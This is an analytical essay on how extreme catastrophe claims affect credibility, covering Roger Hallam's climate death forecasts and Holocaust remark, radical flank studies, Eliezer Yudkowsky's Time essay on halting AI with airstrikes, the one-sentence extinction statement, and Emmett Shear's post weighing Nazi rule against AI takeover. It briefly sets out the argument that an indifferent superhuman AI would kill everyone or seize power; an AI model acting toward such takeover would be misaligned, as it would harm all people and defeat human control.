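Hallam was no more cautious in 2023, when he told an interviewer that a billion deaths were "effectively locked in", so that no realistic cut in emissions could prevent them. Lynas (2023), an environmental writer, disputed this. The claim is also odd coming from a campaigner, because it removes part of the reason for cutting emissions. Climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-check* attributes another claim, that British actuaries had predicted billions of deaths if warming passed 2°C, to a misreading of a table of hypothetical figures. It includes a video of Hallam discussing the supposed prediction.

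In March 2026 Hallam launched a group called 4 Billion Dead, named after the number of people he said were at risk by mid-century. In *4BD Launch Event*, Simmens (2026) told a mailing list of climate campaigners that he was "not a big fan of making claims like that", but praised Hallam's obvious courage and conviction. Simmens doubted Hallam's numbers but trusted his sincerity, which is an unusual way for the two parts of source credibility to diverge.

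### The Holocaust comparison

In November 2019 Hallam gave an interview to the German newspaper Die Zeit to promote his book, Common Sense for the 21st Century. He argued that people had killed millions at regular intervals throughout history, and gave Belgian rule in the Congo as an example. In that context, he said, the Holocaust was "almost a normal event" and, in obscene terms, just another outrage in human history. The Independent's *Extinction Rebellion founder told he is ‘not welcome’ in movement* reports that he also thought Germans' trauma over the Holocaust could paralyse them and stop them from learning.

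Hallam first repeated the comparison, telling the Daily Telegraph that a "global holocaust" was already happening, on a far greater scale. A day later he apologised for the "crass words", as Silk (2019) reported in *Extinction Rebellion founder 'sorry' for Holocaust remarks*. He said he had mentioned the Holocaust because its horror could convey the scale of the climate disaster. Comparing one disaster to another can make the first look bigger or the second look smaller. Unlike King, who had not called terrorism normal, Hallam had in effect called the Holocaust normal, and in a country where publicly playing it down can be a crime.

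XR's branches disowned Hallam within hours. The German branch said that he was no longer welcome, that he was only one of 15 founders, and that he had not discussed his remarks with it beforehand (Martyr, 2019, *XR co-founder*). Extinction Rebellion UK (2019) "unreservedly" denounced the comments and said that exclusion was sometimes necessary. Jewish members warned in *XR Jews Statement on Roger Hallam's Comments in Die Zeit* (2019) that using the Holocaust to make a point leaves survivors feeling vulnerable and may embolden people who already threaten Jews. Politicians also criticized the remarks, including the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, and Robert Habeck, co-leader of the Greens, who might otherwise have been an ally.

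Ullstein, Roger Hallam's German publisher, cancelled his book six days before it was due in shops. Chelsea Green, his American publisher, called the cancellation disappointing and stood by the book and Hallam's main concern, according to The Bookseller's *German publisher drops Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam over Holocaust comment* (2019).

The British branch objected to Hallam's remarks about the Holocaust but kept much of his forecast. Its statement ended with XR's standard description of itself, which said that scientists and others saw societal collapse and mass death as inevitable without rapid action, and human extinction as possible.

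In *Nothing matters to this doomsday cult*, a commentary for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Muno (2019) thought the remark reflected badly on the whole organisation despite the disavowals. It is unclear how many Germans agreed or whether XR lost members. Hallam still had followers and went on to help found Just Stop Oil, which began blocking British oil terminals and roads in 2022.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

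Hallam's forecasts were an extreme case of a common campaigning style. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a less extreme version in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11 described the consequences of climate change in "doom and gloom" terms to provoke negative emotions.

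Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

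The gloomy message had very different effects on these measures:

| Measure | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | At most 2.3 points out of 100, the gain from the most effective of the 11, which made climate change feel closer to home |
| Sharing on social media | Up 12.1%, the largest gain from any of the 11 |
| Support for climate policies | Lower among people whose belief had been low to moderate |
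| Trees planted | Fewer |

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so some people may have run out of patience before they reached the tree-planting task. But Vlasceanu and colleagues still found some negative effects after adjusting for time, and they suggest that frightening material can make planting a few trees seem futile. That would fit earlier research, which found that fear appeals worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help. The fall in policy support is more surprising, because Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

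A campaigner who judges messages by how often people share them would choose the gloomy one, even though it may be losing support among the undecided. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so the sample included few doubters and their reactions had little effect on the averages. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not ask whether participants trusted the message's source, and no message compared climate change with another disaster.

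Making the problem personal may not work any better. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 paper on a similar tournament, found that telling people about their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour.

### The radical flank effect

Even if Hallam put people off, he could have helped other campaigners through the radical flank effect, which is the change in support for moderate groups caused by the presence of more extreme ones. Herbert Haines, an American sociologist, developed the idea in the 1980s while studying how black militancy affected donations to moderate civil rights organisations. The effect may be positive if the moderates look reasonable by contrast, or negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

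*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this with Americans. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose agenda was either moderate (better conditions on farms) or radical (an end to all human use of animal products). Independently of the agenda, the group's tactics were either peaceful marches or actions such as dousing meat lorries in blood and entrails, with some members advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for both groups on seven-point scales.

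| Change in support (points out of 7) | When the first group had radical tactics | When the first group had a radical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| For the first group | −0.95 | −1.93 |
| For the second, moderate group | +0.24 | No reliable change |

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. In different versions, the first group had either a moderate agenda, to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or a radical one, to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its tactics were also either moderate (holding marches) or radical (damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars). The radical tactics raised average support for a separate moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, and willingness to act on its behalf from 48.9 to 53.1. The radical agenda again made no difference to the moderate group. In both experiments,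 the radical tactics raised support by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect.

The result about agendas is the most relevant to catastrophe rankings, because a ranking is something a person says and so is closer to an agenda than to a tactic. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda reduced support for its own group twice as much as the radical tactics did, and it did not increase support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what a group has done than to its agenda. If so, people who hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to risk nuclear war will make other AI safety advocates look moderate may be disappointed.

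Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and no opponent tried to link them. An opponent could easily have linked Hallam with XR because he helped found it. A movement can respond by distancing itself from the speaker, as XR's branches did. Simpson and colleagues think this might strengthen a positive effect, but they did not test it.

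Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022 let researchers look for the effect outside the laboratory. For *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, Ozden and Ostarek (2023) had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative panel before and after the protest. They wanted to know whether people would feel closer to Friends of the Earth, a long-established group that campaigns by conventional means.

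Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,415 people in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Over about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and to support it more. The study had no control group, and news from the annual United Nations climate conference, held in Egypt at the same time, could have made people more aware of both organisations. The link between awareness of one group and support for the other makes it plausible, but does not prove, that radical protest increases support for moderate groups (the radical flank explanation).

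*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, however, reports the largest experiment on the subject, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some participants read about a peaceful march, and others read about an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger reductions. Support for a more moderate group did not rise.

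Smaller studies have found less damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests turned people against the activists but did not measurably reduce support for climate action. Joly found in a survey experiment that people disliked obstructive protests but did not change their minds about the activists' goals. Simpson and colleagues also found no loss of support for climate policy.

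The French study had far more participants, so it could detect small losses that the others would miss. It also compared each protest with a control condition, whereas Simpson and colleagues compared a radical group with a peaceful one. The safest conclusion is that extreme tactics reliably hurt the people who use them, probably slightly reduce support for their policies in some countries, and sometimes help moderates a little.

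### The net zero law and the protest laws

XR demanded that the government declare an emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and be led by a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who would decide on climate policy. XR got part of each demand in 2019, before Hallam's most notorious statements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Ministers ask their official climate advisers about a net zero target. XR launches two weeks later. |
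| April 2019 | XR blocks roads and bridges in central London for over a week. Police make more than 1,000 arrests. |
| 1 May 2019 | The House of Commons declares a climate emergency. |
| June 2019 | Parliament changes the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. Six parliamentary committees announce an advisory citizens' assembly. |
| August 2019 | Hallam forecasts six billion deaths on the BBC. |
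| November 2019 | Die Zeit publishes his remarks about the Holocaust. |
| April 2022 | A new policing act sets a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance. |
| May 2023 | The Public Order Act creates new offences, including "locking on" to people or objects and interfering with major roads. |

XR's protests probably helped bring about the emergency declaration, which was XR's first demand and came days after the blockade ended, but had no legal force. The net zero law was binding, but it set a date 25 years later than XR wanted, and ministers had requested the advice behind it two weeks before XR's public launch. A 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on the effects of 1.5°C of warming had prompted that request. Hallam's two statements came too late to have influenced either decision, and the net zero law stayed in force after he made them.

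The protest laws were a reaction to protesters' tactics. Ministers complained about blocked roads and delayed ambulances, and the new offences cover physical acts, such as protesters gluing themselves in place, regardless of which forecasts they believe. Predictions of mass death may have contributed indirectly to the laws by leading some people to take more drastic action, but many of those protesters would have read similar warnings elsewhere.

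Just Stop Oil's main demand was an end to new licences for oil and gas. The Labour Party promised this before it won the 2024 election. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would stop its street protests because its demand had become government policy. Labour had its own reasons for the promise, and there is no good evidence that the protests caused it. Hallam was already in prison when the group made its announcement. In July 2024 a court had sentenced him to five years, later reduced to four, for conspiring to block the M25 during the week of protests that Ostarek and colleagues studied.

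## Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to risk nuclear war to stop AI

On 29 March 2023, Time magazine published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked human extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war and asked governments to risk such a war to prevent it. Unlike Roger Hallam, who had relied on other people's science, Yudkowsky had helped to found the field he wrote about. He had worked since 2001 on making superhuman AI safe, and he led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

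The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had just released an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

### The argument and the remedy

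Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a superhuman AI that didn't care would use the atoms in our bodies for something else. Humanity would lose any fight with it, much as the 11th century would lose to the 21st. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure would kill everyone. AI research had taken more than 60 years to get this far, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A six-month pause would therefore achieve very little.

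He gave no numerical probability of extinction, but he called it "the obvious thing that would happen" if anyone built such a system under present conditions. His remedy had several parts:

- an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI
- a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would fall as training methods improved
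- the tracking of every GPU sold

The most controversial passage was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

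Whether that risk is worth running depends on numbers that Yudkowsky left out. Suppose a full nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people now alive, extinction would be 1.6 times as bad. If an airstrike raised the chance of nuclear war by 10 percentage points, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 6.25 points (10 ÷ 1.6) to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone would have to reject the strike, because it could remove 5 points at most, while someone nearly certain of extinction could accept it even if it would probably fail. If future generations also count, as in Carl Sagan's arithmetic, a much smaller reduction in the chance of extinction would justify the strike.

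Most AI researchers were far from certain of doom. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them later in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, wrote in response to *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%.

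### What people thought he had proposed

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won’t stop researching" AI. He had not written that. The article quoted the key passage at length, so a careful reader could see the difference, but many people would have read only the headline and the opening.

The article also described a scenario in which the United States and China bomb each other's data centres, which would very probably start a war. Yudkowsky wanted both countries to join the agreement, with the threat aimed at countries outside it. But he hadn't explained how to persuade them to join, and VICE was right that this would be extremely hard.

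Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that the strikes would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the target. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He thought countries should announce in advance what would make them use force, because confusion about this had helped start both world wars. As with Bertrand Russell's threats against the Soviet Union, much of the dispute was about whether critics had left out a condition.

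Another Twitter exchange did more to justify the hostile summaries. Someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. He answered that enough people had to survive, close enough together, to feed themselves and repopulate the planet, because humanity might then still reach the stars one day. He later deleted the post, worried that people would think he was advocating a nuclear first strike.

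The answer didn't advocate nuclear war. But in the essay Yudkowsky had asked countries to accept a risk of nuclear war, and now he was saying how much death he could accept if one happened. Opponents often turn "risk" into "accept" when they repeat a ranking, and this time Yudkowsky had made that change himself. VICE's headline fairly described his preference, even though the article misdescribed his remedy. In the experiments on sacrifice, people were less critical of a tragic choice when it was made with reluctance. Yudkowsky's answer showed none, although his essay was full of grief. In it he had quoted a message from his partner about a child called Nina, who had just lost her first tooth and might never grow up.

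Some critics read Yudkowsky correctly and still objected. One reader of a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said they knew of no treaty that allowed members to attack a country that had neither signed it nor attacked anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be extraordinary but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The reader replied that no treaty had authorised the bombing and that it broke international law. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the example is of little help in judging a strike on a country that could retaliate with them, the case Yudkowsky was most willing to contemplate.

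Yudkowsky described the plan as a last resort and did not expect governments to adopt it. He said he expected everyone to die. Fear appeals are more effective when they reassure people about the remedy, which his warning therefore did not do.

### Reactions at the White House and among safety advocates

The essay came up at a White House press briefing on 30 March, within a day of its publication. According to *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October. The reporter then quoted an expert from MIRI as saying that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

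People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who remarked on the reporter's delivery. When he said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, she replied that the government had a comprehensive process in place. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, identified the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News.

This exchange is weak evidence about the effect of the ranking, because Doocy didn't mention airstrikes or nuclear war. The laughter was a reaction to the extinction claim and his deadpan delivery. Jean-Pierre also gave much the same official answer about the essay as about the more moderate letter.

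Other critics attacked Yudkowsky's expertise and his record as a forecaster, not his motives. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, published the same week, called him self-taught and compared him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted disaster from overpopulation in 1968 and later worked with Sagan on nuclear winter. Unlike participants in the trolley experiments, readers of Time could doubt that the danger was real.

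Safety advocates disagreed about whether the essay would hurt them. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum expected the plan to fail, damage advocates' credibility and alienate people who liked AI but worried about its safety. Another thought extreme talk could win support for moderates, which is known as the radical flank effect. Simpson and colleagues had found this effect for radical tactics but not for radical agendas. A third member argued that so many different people were now worried about AI that damage to Yudkowsky's reputation would not necessarily harm theirs.

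One member sent the essay to four friends outside the movement to see how they would react. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured a drastic slowdown. The second wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. Four friends of someone already interested in the subject are not a representative sample, but these two reactions show that a reader can dislike the essay's tone and still want some of what it proposes.

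### The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety tried almost the opposite approach. In its statement of 30 May, it put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and deliberately avoided saying which was worst or what to do about any of them. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He wanted anyone who shared the general concern to sign, even if they disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. According to its introduction, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

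The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, along with professors from Chinese universities, but no leader of Meta did.

| | Yudkowsky's essay | The one-sentence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing nuclear war | Extinction by AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war |
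| Attached remedy | A worldwide halt, with airstrikes if necessary | None |
| Signatories | One author | More than 350 on the first day |
| First official response | Laughter, then a reference to existing policy | The British prime minister shared it and promised to look at it "very carefully" |
| Later official response | No government adopted the plan | The prime minister quoted it when he announced a new safety institute |

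News coverage of the statement also differed from coverage of the *Time* essay. The statement was 22 words long, so reporters could print all of it and had little reason to paraphrase. Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) opened with "We could all die" and then quoted the full sentence. The essay was hard to summarise without dropping one of its conditions.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded at once, saying he wanted people to be reassured that the government was examining the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. But when a reporter asked him in June whether AI posed an existential risk, he first talked about jobs and misuse, The Independent reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

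In October, Sunak (2023) read out the statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and said leaders had a responsibility to act when the developers themselves gave such warnings. He announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test new models. He also said people need not lose sleep over extinction and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The statement therefore helped him justify research and testing but did not lead him to support binding rules.

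The British effort had also begun before the statement came out. The government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and its *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of the three companies on 24 May, six days before the statement.

The comparison also cannot show that officials were receptive because the statement left out the remedy. Its signatories were far more eminent than Yudkowsky, and in the intervening two months Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate to regulate his industry.

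The signatories no longer agreed when they had a concrete proposal to consider. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have made them liable for certain catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them, after which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

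### Amodei's account of the backlash

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) later blamed sensational warnings for the political turn against AI safety. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through social media. He thought they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without enough evidence. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and the issue became polarised and then gridlocked. He recommended limited rules until stronger evidence of danger appeared.

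Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings, and Lawfare gave a sympathetic account of the essay's history of the debate. Others were annoyed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed that campaigners had made mistakes, including the letter asking for a six-month pause, but blamed the backlash mainly on people with money and power at stake. He also quoted Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who complained that Amodei attacked critics without naming them. Amodei did not name Yudkowsky, though many readers must have thought of him.

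There is evidence that Yudkowsky's words helped opponents. "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, appeared in June 2023, less than three months after Yudkowsky's essay in Time. Andreessen compared people who feared AI to a cult and mentioned airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war to show how far they would go. But he would have opposed strict regulation anyway. In 2025 his firm helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation better than Amodei's.

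Other critics targeted people like Amodei. JD Vance, then a senator, told a hearing in July 2024 that heads of large technology companies warned of terrible dangers and then asked for regulation, which he feared would protect them from competitors. As vice-president, he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to discuss the opportunities of AI, not its safety. His suspicion of self-interest was plausible for executives who had signed the one-sentence statement, but it made little sense for Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop all of them from building more powerful systems.

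The record on gridlock is mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them. He did not cite sensational warnings, though he may have had reasons he did not state. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In Washington, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and Congress passed no general AI safety law that year.

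Opinion polls support Amodei's claim about polarisation but not his explanation. In YouGov's surveys, liberals became much more worried between 2023 and 2026 that AI could end humanity, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. If sensational warnings had put conservatives off, one might expect their concern to have fallen.

### Did blunt statements make room for moderate ones?

Yudkowsky's defenders often appeal to the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can safely support. They argue that a person who calls for airstrikes makes a licence or a safety test look modest. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira and Stewart discussed whether Amodei was moving the window the wrong way by treating the more worried people as unreasonable.

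The timing is at least consistent with the defenders' view. Five days after the essay appeared, 69% of Americans polled by YouGov supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. But YouGov had not asked the question before, and the open letter had drawn far more publicity to that proposal than the essay had.

Politicians were slower to respond. At Altman's Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. By September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were proposing licences for developers of advanced AI, though the proposal did not become law. Between the hearing and the proposal, the Senate had heard from Bengio and Amodei, and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement,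 so these respectable warnings seem a more likely cause of the proposal than Yudkowsky's essay.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that talk of extinction, once largely absent from the Senate, had become acceptable there, and named Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as examples. It also noted that in 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and people were mostly astonished by AI. Since then AI had become much more capable, and data centres had become a political issue. Those changes could have opened the debate even if Yudkowsky had never written for Time.

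In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky recalled telling supporters of a national ban on new data centres that an AI could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They later added a restriction to their proposal on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He thought it plausible that his words had made a difference, but the supporters could easily have thought of the problem themselves. His advice was also much less extreme than the passage about airstrikes.

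### The 2025 book and Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky had little faith in policy before the essay. In 2022 he told people who hoped governments would solve the problem to first try banning research that makes viruses more dangerous, since that would be easier. He later said he was still not optimistic about policy, but that "there is just nothing else left". MIRI also changed direction, and readers of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether an organisation built for theoretical research could make a difference in politics.

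Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They asked for an international ban and suggested monitoring anyone who owned more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024, a very low threshold. The book became a New York Times bestseller, but reviewers were divided. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker wrote that such warnings help the AI industry because they exaggerate the power of its products.

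The book's endorsements suggest that some people with conventional careers still took Yudkowsky seriously after the essay. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, called the book clear and compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI would cause extinction but conceded that this might be a failure of his own imagination. His endorsement suggests that a reader can doubt the book's conclusion and still think its authors are worth hearing. However, publishers print only favourable comments, so the endorsements do not show how many people refused to give one. The audience survey at Soares's Harvard talk found greater concern afterwards, but it did not measure the credibility of either man.

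In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. Support for a ban had therefore spread beyond a few people around MIRI, although the statement did not mention airstrikes or compare AI with nuclear war.

The essay's most notorious passage was still causing Yudkowsky trouble in 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and some people blamed those who had warned of extinction. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he had never written the words "bombing datacenters", which critics had been attributing to him. He had written about states enforcing an international ban, and Time had given him only a day to write the essay. His objection is partly fair. An airstrike is a bombing,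 but "bombing datacenters" leaves out the governments and the ban, so a reader could think it includes an individual's truck bomb attack.

Yudkowsky did not withdraw the ranking. He wrote that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, the United States and China should first demand that it shut the centre down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He thought North Korea would probably not respond with a nuclear attack, but he would not let fear of one prevent the strike. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to avoid such a crisis by gathering the specialised chips in a limited number of places under international supervision.

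Yudkowsky condemned the attack on Altman and said he wanted Altman to live without fear of violence. His main argument against violence was practical. If one company closed, its researchers would join others, and if one researcher died, someone else would soon make a different advance. He chose this argument because it should convince even people who don't share his morals. But in the experiments on trust, people preferred a person who thought killing was simply wrong to one who weighed the consequences. Readers who already distrusted Yudkowsky may therefore have found his argument less reassuring than a flat rejection of violence.

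## Permanent human dictatorship ranked against AI takeover

Yudkowsky compared extinction by AI with nuclear war. Others who worry about AI have compared an AI catastrophe with tyranny, and they disagree about which would be worse. In 2023 Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, wrote that he would prefer permanent Nazi rule to an even chance of losing everything of value. In January 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford, argued that the world might fare worse if a human used AI to seize power than if an AI seized power for itself. Specialists were the main audience for Davidson's argument, while Shear's remark became news when he briefly ran OpenAI.

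### Shear's post about the Nazis

Shear made the remark on X, formerly Twitter, in the replies to someone else's poll. A Futurism article, reposted as AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Posted Edgelord Tweets About Rape and Nazis*, says the poll asked whether people would prefer someone evil to take over the world or AI to destroy all of humanity. According to NBC News' *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear has a freewheeling approach to social media*, the poll was aimed at people in the AI community, and Shear first replied that people were "not nearly scared enough of getting paper clipped". (The phrase comes from a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything in order to make paper clips.)

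He went further in the discussion that followed. He began by calling the Nazis very evil, but wrote that he would sooner see them "take over the world forever" than risk "the end of all value" on a coin flip.

The poll, as Futurism described it, was a choice between a tyrant and certain destruction. Shear was willing to accept the tyrant to avoid even a 50% chance of destruction, a much stronger preference. Because he wrote "forever", he also could not rely on Bertrand Russell's argument that tyranny can end.

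Shear proposed no remedy in the post, and the policy he supported elsewhere was fairly moderate. Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* quotes him saying in September 2023 that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, the world should aim for 1 or 2, whereas a pause would mean 0. He called himself a doomer but was enthusiastic about almost every other technology. 404 Media's *Emmett Shear* reports that he put the chance of an AI apocalypse at 5% to 50%, so the coin flip's 50% was at the top of his range.

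Hardly anyone outside the discussion seems to have noticed the post at first. Shear had posted more than 10,000 times in a year, mostly in replies, and NBC News found that his posts had drawn relatively little attention. That changed on 19 November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which had just fired Sam Altman, made Shear interim chief executive (Henshall, 2023, *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*). Journalists immediately began reading his old posts. VentureBeat said the ones that caused trouble went back just a few months.

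Most of the criticism concerned Shear's judgement and the board's. Chris Stokel-Walker, a British journalist, thought the board had "skipped or sped up due diligence". VentureBeat asked whether anyone had vetted Shear properly, and Gizmodo thought the board should have gone through his posts and deleted the bad ones. A Bloomberg report, which the South China Morning Post ran as *OpenAI’s new ‘super opinionated’ CEO Emmett Shear*, warned that his lack of a filter might create problems.

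Futurism said it did not think Shear believed the Nazis were good, but it called the post "a horrible look" and wondered what he believed in private and how safe OpenAI would be under him. Roger Hallam had been treated far more harshly for his remarks about the Holocaust, probably because he called it almost normal, whereas Shear's comparison only works if the Nazis are about the worst rulers a reader can imagine.

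NBC News, Futurism and Gizmodo all kept the coin flip, although Gizmodo cut the opening words, in which Shear called the Nazis very evil. VentureBeat's own summary left out much more. It said that Shear had waded into "fringe conversations around rape fantasies and nazis". This combined the post with an unrelated one about sex and did not mention AI, so a reader of the summary could not have known that he was comparing two catastrophes.

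Shear left after about 72 hours, when Altman returned. There is little reason to think his post caused his departure, since more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear wrote he was "deeply pleased by this result".

Vinod Khosla did call for Shear's resignation, but in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he directed his anger at the board and what he called its "religion" of effective altruism. As OpenAI's first venture capital investor, he also had a financial stake in the company. Shear's post gave his critics something to quote, but it did not start the dispute.

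Any effect on the slowdown Shear wanted is equally hard to find. When he took the job, he assured people that the board supported "commercializing our awesome models", and his three days in the role would have been too short to change much anyway.

### The arithmetic of dictatorship against a gamble

Shear's preference can be written as an inequality. Give a free future a value of 100 and a future containing nothing of value 0. Let D be the value of a permanent dictatorship, M the value of a future after an AI takeover, and p the chance that the gamble ends in a takeover. If the gamble otherwise leads to a free future, its expected value is pM + (1 − p) × 100. Dictatorship is therefore better when

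D > pM + (1 − p) × 100.

Shear's coin flip carries a 0.5 probability of "the end of all value", which suggests an outcome worth 0. If a free world is worth 100, the coin flip has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Someone who goes by expected value and shares Shear's preference for permanent Nazi rule over the coin flip must think that a world under such rule would be more than half as good as a free one.

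Now suppose that p is 0.1 and that M is 20 because the AI would leave some things of value. The right-hand side becomes 2 + 90 = 92, so the dictatorship would have to be nearly as good as freedom. The table gives the value D must exceed for other combinations of p and M.

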